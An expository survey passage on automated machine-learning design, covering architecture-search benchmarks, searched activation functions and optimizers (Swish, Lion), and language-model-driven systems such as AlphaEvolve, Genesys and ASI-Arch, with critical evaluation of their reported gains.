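Few groups had the computing power to repeat such comparisons, so researchers built tables of precomputed results. NAS-Bench-101 contains 423,624 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its cells have at most seven nodes and nine connections, with a choice of three operations, according to *FreeREA* (2022). Its builders trained every network for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, three times each (*Omnipresent Yet Overlooked*, 2025). That makes about five million training runs, which took 120 years of processor time on Google's TPU chips, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021).

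*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) uses a smaller space so that methods with shared weights can run on it too. Each cell has four nodes joined by six connections, and each connection takes one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The benchmark includes each cell's results on three datasets, with accuracy recorded after every epoch.

With such a table, a search program looks up a candidate's accuracy instead of training the candidate. A researcher can repeat a search hundreds of times on an ordinary processor, measure how much the results depend on luck, and see how far the winner falls short of the best network in the table. Every network is also trained with the same recipe. But both spaces are tiny and contain only familiar operations. A method may do well on one table and fail elsewhere, so *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) brought many of these benchmarks together to test how well results carry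 over from one to another.

### Searching for speed on real hardware

Architecture search has clearly helped in some cases. MnasNet, a 2018 architecture search from Google, timed each candidate on a Pixel phone and rewarded a combination of accuracy and speed. It found a network 1.8 times as fast as MobileNetV2, a leading hand-designed phone network, with slightly higher accuracy. EfficientNet (2019) started from a small network found by a similar search, then enlarged its depth, width and image size together by a fixed rule. The search for that small network counted arithmetic operations instead of measuring speed on a device, and much of EfficientNet's success came from the hand-made scaling rule.

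Speed is a better target for search than accuracy alone in a space like that of DARTS. Architectures with nearly equal accuracy can run at very different speeds, and a timing is less noisy than a training result. Speed is also hard for people to predict. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, point out that an operation with less arithmetic can take longer if it uses the chip poorly. *SNAC-Pack 2.0* (2026), a search tool for networks on reprogrammable chips, describes the same problem with counting bit operations. It uses a trained model to predict each candidate's delay and use of chip resources, because building every candidate for the chip would take too long.

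### Conventional search in current language models

Training thousands of large language models to compare them is impractical, so several current methods start from a model that has already been trained. NVIDIA's Puzzle starts with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and searches for more efficient replacements for their parts. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately. Puzzle allows six versions of the attention part and nine of the feed-forward part, ranging from the full original to removing the part entirely. That gives 54 options per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.

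Bercovich and colleagues avoid testing whole candidates. They train each replacement part on its own to imitate the original part, using about a billion tokens (pieces of text). Because they train attention and feed-forward parts separately, they need at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 parts instead of 54 × 80 = 4,320 complete layers. They then measure each part's speed and memory use on the target chip. To estimate the damage it does, they put it alone into the original model and measure how far the predicted word probabilities move. In simplified form, the search solves this problem:

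$$\min_x \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\, x_{ij} \le T, \quad \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, x_{ij} \le M, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for each layer } i$$

Here x_ij is 1 if layer i uses option j and 0 otherwise, d is the estimated damage, t is the running time, m is the memory, and T and M are the limits on time and memory. A standard solver finds a good answer within seconds.

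Adding up the damage assumes that the replacements don't affect one another, which is not quite true. Bercovich and colleagues therefore finish with distillation, training the assembled model to reproduce the original's outputs. A final run on 45 billion tokens raised their 51-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 78.39 to 80.20, compared with 81.66 for the original. Across benchmarks, the smaller model kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy and processed 2.17 times as much text per second.

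NVIDIA still uses architecture search. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes cutting a 120-billion-parameter model to 74 billion with a method closer to DARTS. Gradient descent trains a "router" to choose the layout, using one loss for imitating the parent model and another for staying within a size limit. Only the imitation loss trains the model's weights. NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron (2025) also begins with a trained model. Its designers froze the feed-forward weights, used a search to find the few layers that most need full attention, and put more efficient attention blocks in the others.

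Other searches design hybrid models, which mix attention with other kinds of layer, to train from scratch. The layers can be combined in many orders and proportions. *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) searches over small models and then enlarges the best layouts with its own scaling rules. At sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters, it reports lower validation loss than Meta's Llama 3.2 and earlier designs, and average gains of up to about 2% on downstream tasks. Testing the layouts at the larger sizes provides evidence beyond their small-scale ranking.

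Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for models that run on phones and laptops. The company trained candidates, scored them on more than 50 internal evaluations, and timed them on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop chip. It dropped candidates that exceeded its limits on delay or memory. The search space included many recent alternatives to attention, but the search repeatedly selected a simple mix of short convolutions and a few attention layers. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers. On a newer Samsung phone, it generated 69.8 tokens per second after a 1,000-token prompt, compared with 54.6 for Llama-3.2-1B. Google's Gemma-3-1B was nearly as fast at generating text and faster at reading the prompt.

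Liquid AI's earlier evolutionary search used perplexity as a proxy for quality and cache size as a proxy for efficiency, but neither reliably predicted task scores or real device performance. The company found that switching to direct measurements mattered much more than the details of the search space or the search method. The best layout also depends on the hardware. Bercovich and colleagues explain that for a device with little memory that handles one request at a time, Puzzle's solver strongly favors shrinking the feed-forward parts, because a smaller attention cache saves little there. A team that changes chips can keep the trained parts but has to measure their speed again and rerun the solver.

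## Searching for activation functions and optimizers

The searches described so far mostly arranged ready-made layers and kept human-designed activation functions and optimizers. Both are short formulas, so a program can search for them too. Researchers at Google began doing this in 2017, and later searches also assembled short programs. A new formula is easy to reuse because anyone can swap it into an existing network by changing a few lines of code.

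### An activation function from two lists

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built each candidate from a "core unit" with two inputs. The unit applies a one-input (unary) function to each input and joins the two results with a two-input (binary) function:

$$b\big(u_1(x_1),\, u_2(x_2)\big)$$

They listed 25 unary functions, including x itself, x², |x|, sin(x), the sigmoid σ(x) and multiplication by a trainable number β. The ten binary functions included addition, multiplication, division, the maximum and σ(x₁)·x₂. In a candidate with one core unit, both inputs are the weighted total that the activation function normally receives. The lists give 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 such candidates, few enough to test them all. Repeating the core unit several times raises the number to about 10¹², so for the larger spaces a controller like Zoph and Le's generated formulas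 piece by piece. Each candidate replaced the ReLU in a small image classifier, which the program trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and scored by validation accuracy.

Complicated formulas consistently did worse than simple ones. The team retested eight of the best on three larger networks, and six held up. One of the failures, x·(sinh⁻¹x)², reached only 85.1% on a network where the ReLU reached 93.8%. The team chose one winner for further tests and named it Swish:

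$$\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x)$$

Swish uses only one core unit, which combines βx and x with the function σ(x₁)·x₂ to give σ(βx)·x. For the total of −2.0 in the first section's example, Swish with β = 1 gives −2.0 × 0.12 = −0.24, while the ReLU gives 0. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, and very negative ones give outputs close to zero. As β grows, the curve approaches the ReLU.

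The team then put Swish into ImageNet networks that people had designed with the ReLU. Ranges in the table cover three training runs.

| Network | ReLU | Swish | Best hand-designed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 72.0% | 74.2% | PReLU, 74.2% |
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.5–73.8% | 74.9–75.2% | PReLU, 74.6–74.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4% | 78.7% | Softplus, 78.7% |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2% | 79.3% | Softplus, 79.6% |
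| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.5–79.8% | 80.2–80.3% | Softplus, 80.1–80.4% |

Swish's gains over the ReLU were largest on the two phone-sized networks. (The paper's abstract reports a gain of only 0.9 points for Mobile NASNet-A, less than its results imply.) On every network, some older hand-designed function matched Swish closely or beat it, but it was not always the same function, and softplus did badly at translation. The argument for using Swish was that it worked reasonably well everywhere.

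Swish was also not entirely new, since with β fixed at 1 it is a function that Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had already proposed for reinforcement learning. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits them with that version and calls Swish the first activation function found by an automated search. The fixed version did about as well as the trainable one in most tests. The team's search had therefore found a little-known function among thousands, and the team had shown that it worked in many settings.

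### Update rules written as formulas

Adam, the most widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients g (called momentum), and v, the average of their squares. It moves each weight by m/√v times the learning rate, which makes step sizes more similar for weights with large and small gradients.

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a controller to write alternatives. It picks two operands, a unary function for each and a binary function to join them:

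$$\Delta w = \lambda \, b\big(u_1(op_1),\, u_2(op_2)\big)$$

Here λ is the learning rate. The result can serve as the weight's step or as an operand in another round, up to four rounds in all. The team supplied these options:

| Part of the formula | Options |
|---|---|
| Gradient operands | g, g² and g³; a running average of each; the signs of g and m |
| Other operands | 1; 2; random noise; the weight times 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001; the complete Adam step; the complete step of RMSProp, a similar optimizer |
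| Schedule operands | Linear, cyclical and restarting decay; noise that fades during training |
| Unary functions | x, −x, eˣ, log\|x\|, √\|x\|, sign(x); clipping at 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵; setting a random 10%, 30% or 50% of values to zero |
| Binary functions | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, exponentiation, keeping only the left input |

The full list was too large to search well, so each experiment used a subset that allowed between 10⁶ and 10¹¹ possible rules. To test a rule, the program tried seven learning rates for one epoch each on 10,000 images, then trained a two-layer convolutional network for five epochs at the best rate. Each test took less than ten minutes, and a search usually finished within a day on 100 CPUs.

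Many of the good formulas contained sign(g)·sign(m), which is +1 if the current gradient points the same way as its recent average and −1 if it does not. Bello and colleagues named two families of rules built on it. Their basic versions are:

$$\text{PowerSign: } \Delta w = \lambda\, e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AddSign: } \Delta w = \lambda\,\big(1 + \text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)\big)\, g$$

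PowerSign multiplies the ordinary gradient step by 2.72 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and by 0.37 when their signs differ. AddSign doubles the step when the signs agree and skips it when they differ. On ImageNet, a PowerSign variant raised a small network's accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9%. On the Penn Treebank text, both rules did worse than Adam, with perplexities of 64.8 and 65.2 against 63.3, though the team had first adjusted the tuning ranges using Adam, which may have favored Adam.

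Both rules later did worse than AdamW, the standard variant of Adam. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) tuned both on a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images. PowerSign reached 78.95% accuracy and AddSign 78.50%, compared with 80.12% for AdamW. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the search space, which let the controller use the running averages but not change how the optimizer computes them.

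### Whole learning algorithms from basic mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed nearly all the ready-made parts, including the gradient. Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup fills the memory with starting values, Predict computes an answer for one example, and Learn uses the correct label to change the stored numbers. All three draw on 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplication, the sine and the average. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

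Working programs are very rare in such a space. Random search found one acceptable program in ten million even when the task was to fit a linear formula to data and the operations and program lengths were restricted to suit it. The team therefore used regularized evolution, starting from empty programs, and made the tests small enough for one processor core to check thousands of candidates per second.

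In one experiment, small networks with random weights labeled the data, and evolution had to find a program that predicted the labels. When a single network provided the labels, the evolved program stored that network's weights as constants. This was no longer possible with 100 different networks, and evolution instead found a program that learned the weights by gradient descent, including code for backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients layer by layer). The researchers had made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs.

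They lifted that restriction for the main experiment, which used 10,000 processes. Each run took five days, equivalent to about 137 years on a single core. The task was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The best program scored 84.06% on full-size images, compared with 82.22% for a tuned two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs, scaled its gradients to a fixed length and averaged its weights over time, all of which were already known techniques in some form. The search space could not express convolution, so the program could not compete with modern image classifiers.

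### Changing the transformer's own code

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to a network that people used in practice. Each candidate was a program for one block of a transformer language model, written in basic operations from the TensorFlow programming library. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. The search began with copies of the standard transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length became numerically unstable within five minutes of training.

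So and colleagues scored each candidate by its perplexity after a fixed amount of computing time, so a change could slow each training step as long as it saved enough steps. They stopped weak candidates early and ran the strong ones for seven hours instead of the intended 24. Each test then took 1.1 hours on average, and testing about 25,000 candidates took roughly 1,150 days of TPU time. The team retrained the best 100 to choose the winner.

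Two changes produced most of the improvement. The first squares the output of the ReLU, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −3 still gives 0. The second adds a small convolution to attention, mixing each value with the corresponding values at the two preceding positions in the text. With 537 million parameters, the new model, Primer, matched Google's original T5 design with 4.2 times less computation. In a fairer comparison, against a transformer that already included the best known improvements, it needed half as much computation. David So and colleagues warn that such ratios grow if the older model trains for longer than it needs to.

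Many of the changes in the winning program were useless or harmful. It multiplied some values by −1.12, which made no difference, and shared weights between two parts of attention, which generally hurt performance. Widening the feed-forward part helped a great deal at 35 million parameters but less in larger models. After testing the changes one at a time, the researchers recommended a version with only the two main changes.

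### Lion: from AdamW to a shorter rule

Chen and colleagues searched for an optimizer written as a short program, in which each statement calls one of about 45 mathematical functions. At every training step, the program receives a weight w, its gradient g, the learning rate η and two stored variables. It returns the update for the weight and new values for the stored variables. The search could therefore change how the optimizer tracks past gradients, which the 2017 search could not.

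#### The starting program and its mutations

The search started from AdamW. In simplified form, its program is:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad \text{step} = \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + 0.01\,w\right)$$

The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly toward zero. This search also needed a good starting point, since the best of more than two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

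From there the team used regularized evolution with a population of 1,000 and samples of two. Each copied program received one of three mutations:

1. Insert a new statement with a random function and random inputs.
2. Delete a random statement.
3. Change one input of a statement, by swapping in another variable or by replacing or rescaling a constant.

Each mutation changes only one statement, but an improvement may need several changes together. The search therefore let programs keep statements that had no effect on the output, since a later mutation could make them useful. By the end of a run, about 70% of statements had no effect.

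#### Skipping redundant programs

Before running a candidate, the system traced it without doing the arithmetic. The trace rejected programs that would fail, for example because two variables had incompatible shapes. It also marked statements that did not affect the output and gave each program an identifier that depended only on how it computed its output from its inputs. Programs that differed only in variable names or in statements that did not affect the output got the same identifier, so the system could look up the earlier score instead of training again, as it did for about 89% of programs. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them.

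Each test trained a tiny model, such as a three-layer vision transformer on a tenth of ImageNet, and took at most 20 minutes on one TPU chip. Each search ran on 100 chips for about three days. The team ran five searches starting from AdamW and then another round starting from the best program found, using about 3,000 TPU-days in total.

#### Larger and larger tests

The programs were ultimately used on tasks more than 10,000 times larger than these tests, and a program can become too specialized for small models. Chen and colleagues checked for this by scoring programs on a task about 500 times larger than the search task. In one run, scores on the larger task began to fall 15% of the way through, while scores on the search task kept rising. In another run, this happened 90% of the way through, and that run's programs did better on the larger task.

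The team selected the best programs by testing them on progressively larger tasks. If a program beat the baseline on a task ten times the original size, they tested it on one 100 times the original size. They discarded the rest.

#### Simplification by hand

The program that survived was still hard to read. The system removed the dead statements automatically, and people did most of the rest:

1. They deleted a clipping step and an arcsine after finding that results were no worse without them. They also deleted a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next training step overwrote.
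2. They noticed that three statements squared m, took the square root and divided m by the result. This leaves only the sign of m, either +1 or −1.
3. They merged two running averages, with constants of 0.9 and about 1.1, into one with a constant of 0.99.

The constant in the raw program was closer to 1.109, and 0.9 × 1.109 is about 0.998. An average with that constant would reach back roughly five times as far as one with 0.99, so even the default setting is partly a human choice.

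#### The rule and one step

The result is Lion:

$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g$$
$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big)$$
$$m_{\text{new}} = \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

By default β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99, and λ here sets the strength of weight decay. Suppose the momentum m is 0.2 and the current gradient g is −0.5. The combined value is

$$c = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.18 - 0.05 = 0.13$$

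Its sign is +1, so, ignoring weight decay, the weight moves down by exactly η. The current gradient alone would have moved the weight up, but only a gradient below −1.8 would have outweighed the momentum. Lion then updates the momentum to 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.193.

Every weight moves by the same amount, whether c is 0.13 or 13. These steps are usually larger than AdamW's, so Lion needs a lower learning rate. Lion stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. The team could train one vision transformer on 8 chips with Lion but needed at least 16 with AdamW.

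People had already designed optimizers that use only the sign, such as signSGD. Lion's new feature is its pair of constants, which lets it keep a long memory and still give the current gradient some weight. With a single constant, the same vision transformer reached at most 79.90%, below AdamW's 80.12%, while Lion reached 80.77%. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates, though the best optimizer it found kept parts of Adam.

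#### Where Lion helped

Lion's advantage depended heavily on the task. The vision transformer gained 2 points on ImageNet without strong data augmentation but only 0.65 points with it, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gained 0.1. In pre-training on a huge image collection, Lion reached the same accuracy with as little as a fifth of the computation. Medium-sized language models trained about 1.5 times as fast with Lion on two academic datasets. But for language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, although Lion's average scores on language tasks were slightly higher. Lion also works better with large batches and probably has no advantage when a batch holds fewer than 64 examples. The clearest benefit of Lion for training large language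 models is therefore the memory it saves.

### When the rule is itself a network

Learned optimizers replace the update formula with a trained network. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimizer in which a very small network computes the step for each weight from its recent gradients. A larger recurrent network takes in information about each group of weights, the loss and the share of training completed, and sets the small network's own weights. The optimizer can therefore change its behavior during a run, for example by shortening its steps toward the end.

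Metz and colleagues trained VeLO by having it train many other models to completion. They varied VeLO's weights slightly at random, compared the other models' final losses and moved the weights in the direction that lowered those losses. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, about 40 times as much TPU time as the Lion search, though perhaps on different chips. On 83 small test tasks, VeLO needed no tuning and always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast.

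These tasks resembled the ones VeLO had learned from, and each took less than an hour on one chip. Chen and colleagues argue that learned optimizers struggle with much larger models and longer training. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO must also be given the number of training steps in advance. A person can read Lion's three lines, delete a useless term or adapt the rule to a new case, but nobody can do that with VeLO's weights.

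### What people adopted, and what they designed by hand

The Swish family spread most widely, and its fixed version is now usually called SiLU. In 2021, the strengthened transformer from So and colleagues already used SiLU inside SwiGLU, a feed-forward layer that multiplies two sets of values together. Meta's Llama models later used SwiGLU too. People designed this layer by hand around an activation function that came from a search. Google put Lion into the system that predicts clicks on its search ads, but AdamW remained a common default optimizer.

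Keller Jordan designed Muon, one of the most successful new optimizers, by hand and published it in 2024. Lion evens out the size of each number in the update separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's update as a matrix and makes its independent directions about equally strong. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a public benchmark for training a small language model, a tuned Muon recipe reaches the target loss in 3,250 steps, compared with 5,625 for an AdamW recipe. The Lion search could not have found Muon, because its function list did not include matrix multiplication.

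### Agents that rewrite the optimizer during training

Bai and colleagues' system, OPAL, uses a language-model agent to design the optimizer during a single training run. The agent can rewrite two programs as the network trains. One takes measurements the agent chooses, such as how often a layer's gradients reverse direction, and the other computes the weight updates. The agent can write any code instead of choosing from a fixed list of operations.

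In practice, the agent mostly chose and combined known methods. In many runs, it switched the main weight matrices from AdamW to Muon and then adjusted the learning rate separately for different parts of the network. It also responded to problems during training. When the researchers secretly fed an image classifier four stretches of random images and labels, accuracy fell by 50 points during the first and 66 during the second. The agent then wrote a filter that held back suspicious batches, and accuracy fell by 12 points during the third stretch and did not fall during the fourth.

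OPAL is most useful when nobody has tuned the settings. On a small model for Amharic text, the published recipe scored 83.48 bits per sentence (lower is better), and OPAL improved this to 81.11 in one run. Trying several learning rates with a fixed optimizer gave 80.89, so ordinary tuning could achieve most of the gain, but it required extra runs. When OPAL started from that tuned recipe, it reached 80.73. On the heavily tuned public benchmark, its gains were smaller.

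In training one image generator, about 100 decisions by the agent cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the graphics processors. Training takes 1% to 14% longer if it continues while the agent makes a decision, and up to 4.4 times as long if it pauses. But Bai and colleagues ran most experiments only once, and an agent that improvises makes a run harder to reproduce. *RSI-Opt* (2026) also evolves the policy that guides such an agent from run to run, again with Adam, Muon and other established optimizers as building blocks.

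### What stayed manual

In every search over formulas or programs, people chose the available operations, and their choices favored what they already knew. Bello and colleagues included complete Adam and RMSProp steps as building blocks. Chen and colleagues left out loops and conditional statements after early trials showed no benefit from them, and they acknowledge that their search space favors optimizers similar to existing ones.

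People also chose the test tasks, and their choices affected what the search found. When Chen and colleagues used less data in the tests, the search more often found optimizers that guard against overfitting. Real and colleagues saw the same effect in a controlled comparison. With 80 training examples, evolution added noise to the network to guard against overfitting in 8 of 30 runs, and with 800 examples it never did.

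Simplifying a winning program took judgment as well as time. Some programs in AutoML-Zero computed a setting such as the learning rate from unrelated values that happened to work well on the search tasks. The result was wrong for new tasks, so the researchers had to find these lines and replace them with a constant they could tune. OPAL's code only has to work for one run, so it avoids this work but doesn't produce a rule that others can simply adopt.

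People still decided whether to adopt each rule. They had to weigh a gain on someone else's benchmark against the effort of retuning a training setup that already worked. Bello and colleagues tested PowerSign in a translation system whose settings others had tuned for Adam, and Lion needs a new learning rate and weight decay before it can be tested fairly.

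## Letting a language model write the candidates

Most of the searches described so far could use only the parts that people had listed, but a language model can also write operations outside that list. Researchers first used language models to replace only the mutation step of an evolutionary search. Later systems also use them to read papers, review proposals, fix bugs and interpret results.

### Language models as a source of mutations

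*EvoPrompting* (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023) started from a few hand-designed networks written in Python. To build a prompt, the program picked two good networks as parents and pasted in each one's code under a comment giving its size and validation accuracy. The prompt ended with a third comment, giving the target size and accuracy for a new network, and the first line of that network's code, for the language model to continue. The targets were 10% smaller than the smallest parent and 2% more accurate than the best one, so if the smallest parent had 4,800 parameters, the target was about 4,300.

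The language model, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, wrote 1,600 networks over ten rounds. The program trained each one that worked and scored it by multiplying its size by its validation error, with lower results being better. A tiny, useless network could do well on that measure, so the program also rejected any network whose error was too high. Between rounds it trained a short set of extra input values, which adapted the language model to the task without changing its weights.

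With prompting alone, using examples only from the starting networks, PaLM produced larger and less accurate designs than the full method did. On CLRS, a benchmark in which networks learn to imitate classic algorithms such as sorting, the full method beat the previous best network on 21 of 30 tasks and raised accuracy on heapsort from 31.0% to 69.9%. But the CLRS search rewrote only one component of that network, starting from nine hand-written versions of it, so it covered much less than "any Python program".

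### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, had a language model rewrite a single Python function of at most 20 lines. It drew millions of samples from the model, and each candidate had to finish its test within 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits whole files in any programming language. It needs only thousands of samples and can test a candidate for hours on AI chips.

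The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. Select a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. Put their code and scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background material from the user.
3. Have a Gemini model write a child, usually as a set of edits that give the old lines and their replacements.
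4. Run the child on small tests first, and on harder ones only if it does well.
5. Store the child and its scores in the database, which keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier. The prompt shows the current program, with 86.2% accuracy, and an earlier one with 79.6%. The reply notes that the current network has only three blocks of layers, increases the number to six and replaces Adam with AdamW. Many engineers would have suggested the same changes, but the system can test thousands of such edits and build on the ones that help. Results were clearly worse when the team had the model edit the same starting program every time, though they ran this test on mathematical problems, not neural networks.

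### Faster code for training and running models

AlphaEvolve's main results for AI were speedups of existing computations. The first row of the table is about a kernel, a program that runs one operation on a chip. For this kernel, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip.

| Target | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | Timing on real chips, with half of the input sizes held back from the search |
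| Attention code on GPUs | 32% faster | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then confirmation by experts |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU chip | Fewer bits needed | Confirmation by chip designers |
| Assigning jobs to data-center machines | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | Simulation on unseen workloads, then measurement in use |

The circuit result mattered less than it sounds, because software that Google uses later in the design process found the same saving independently. Novikov and colleagues say the work on the kernel fell from several months to days, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it fell from weeks to days.

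None of these changes affects what a neural network learns, so the evaluator only has to confirm that the program still works and measure its speed or cost. Scoring a new architecture is much harder because it requires training runs.

### Genesys: proposers, coders and verifiers

Cheng, Clark and Richardson addressed that harder problem in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025). Their system, Genesys, searches for the block of layers that a language model repeats. It starts from five designs made by people, including the standard transformer and Mamba2, a newer alternative to attention.

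A language model called the proposer picks one or two earlier designs, consults a library of 297 papers and writes a research proposal. A reviewer scores the proposal and compares it with past ones. If the proposal passes, a planner decides which part to write next, a coder writes it and an observer rates the code. Verifiers then train the finished design and run benchmarks.

Genesys can check such varied designs because they all follow one format. Every block takes an array of numbers, with a set of values for each position in the text, and must return an array of the same shape, so any valid block fits into the same surrounding model. An ordinary program, the symbolic checker, reads and runs the code to confirm that gradients can pass through it, that it is stable and fast enough, and that it never uses information from later positions in the text. A block that did could use the very word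 it is supposed to predict and get an excellent but meaningless score.

Each block is also a tree of smaller units that follow the same format. Genesys can replace one unit, combine units from two designs, or write a new block one unit at a time and keep each unit that passes. Suppose a block has N = 6 units and the coder gets each one right with probability q = 0.5. The average number of attempts is then:

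$$\text{whole block at once: } \frac{1}{q^N} = 64 \qquad\qquad \text{unit by unit: } \frac{N}{q} = 12$$

The 12 attempts are also shorter, since each produces only one unit. In a test on 100 proposals, the full system wrote valid code for 92%. The rate fell to 73% without unit-by-unit writing and to 30% without the symbolic checker, which is a conventional program. Removing the planner or the observer, which are both language models, barely changed it (91% and 89%).

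To limit compute, Genesys trains fewer designs at each larger size. The plan allows 1,000 models with 14 million parameters, trained on 0.7 billion tokens each, but only five with 350 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens each. The system releases the larger training runs gradually so that early designs cannot use them all. It produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. Over the first 300 designs, average benchmark performance in the population rose by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 when the search ignored training results.

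Cheng and colleagues report that their designs beat the known architectures on six of nine benchmarks at the largest size. For each benchmark they used the best of five new designs, and no single design beat all the known architectures on more than three benchmarks. The best new design, a transformer with modified attention, averaged 61.81% accuracy, compared with 61.78% for the standard transformer. The other four averaged between 59.05% and 60.61%, below the standard transformer and two other human designs, Mamba2 and RWKV7. Genesys therefore roughly matched human designs at this size but did not clearly improve on them.

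### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a larger claim for ASI-Arch, their system that searches for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every position in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each position, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The baseline was DeltaNet, a hand-designed linear-attention network.

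In ASI-Arch, one language model proposes a design and writes its code, another fixes crashes and a third analyzes the results. The proposer also sees relevant entries from a summary of about 100 papers. The system scores each design with:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big]$$

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and benchmark scores, and the sigmoid σ limits the effect of extreme values. J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as novelty, simplicity and efficiency.

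ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The team retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters and called 105 of those state-of-the-art. They trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The first version of the paper, in July 2025, compared the work to AlphaGo and claimed the first scaling law for scientific discovery. The evidence was a graph showing that the number of successful designs rose almost linearly as the system ran more experiments. Critics called the language inflated and suspected that random variation explained the winners' scores. They also asked whether thousands of rounds of selection had overfitted the designs to the benchmarks. The current version has a plainer title and claims only near-linear growth.

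A straight line here is weak evidence of a scaling law. If a constant share of designs passes a fixed bar, the total rises in a straight line even if the designs never get better. The first bar was also low, since 76% of candidates passed it. A more useful law would predict how good the best design becomes as computing power grows. Xu and colleagues report that the loss and benchmark scores of their top 50 designs kept improving, but they don't give such a law.

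The benchmark gains are small. The best design averaged 52.01% at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2. The paper describes the best design's gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but the two gains are only 0.97 and 0.34 points, and the table gives one score per model, with no range across training runs. In the same table, Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scores 0.58 points below DeltaNet.

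The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search and 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the gain on the new benchmarks as evidence against overfitting, but the gain would also be smaller there if selection had partly fitted the designs to the first set. Perplexity is better evidence of a real gain. On WikiText, all five finalists predicted text better than all three hand-designed models, and the best had a perplexity of 15.77 against Mamba2's 16.66.

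But the five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In a comparison with equal training time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text, which might have reduced the finalists' lead.

The revised paper answers some of the doubts. Two shorter reruns with a newer language model improved at almost the same rate. This suggests that the search process is repeatable, but the reruns don't test whether the five finalists would beat DeltaNet again. ASI-Arch also produced a usable design in 37.4% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The team then turned patterns in the 105 designs into general rules and applied them to three other networks, which gained 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points.

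### What took the place of the search space

People no longer list the operations, but the language model's training data, the prompt, the code template and the evaluator still limit the search.

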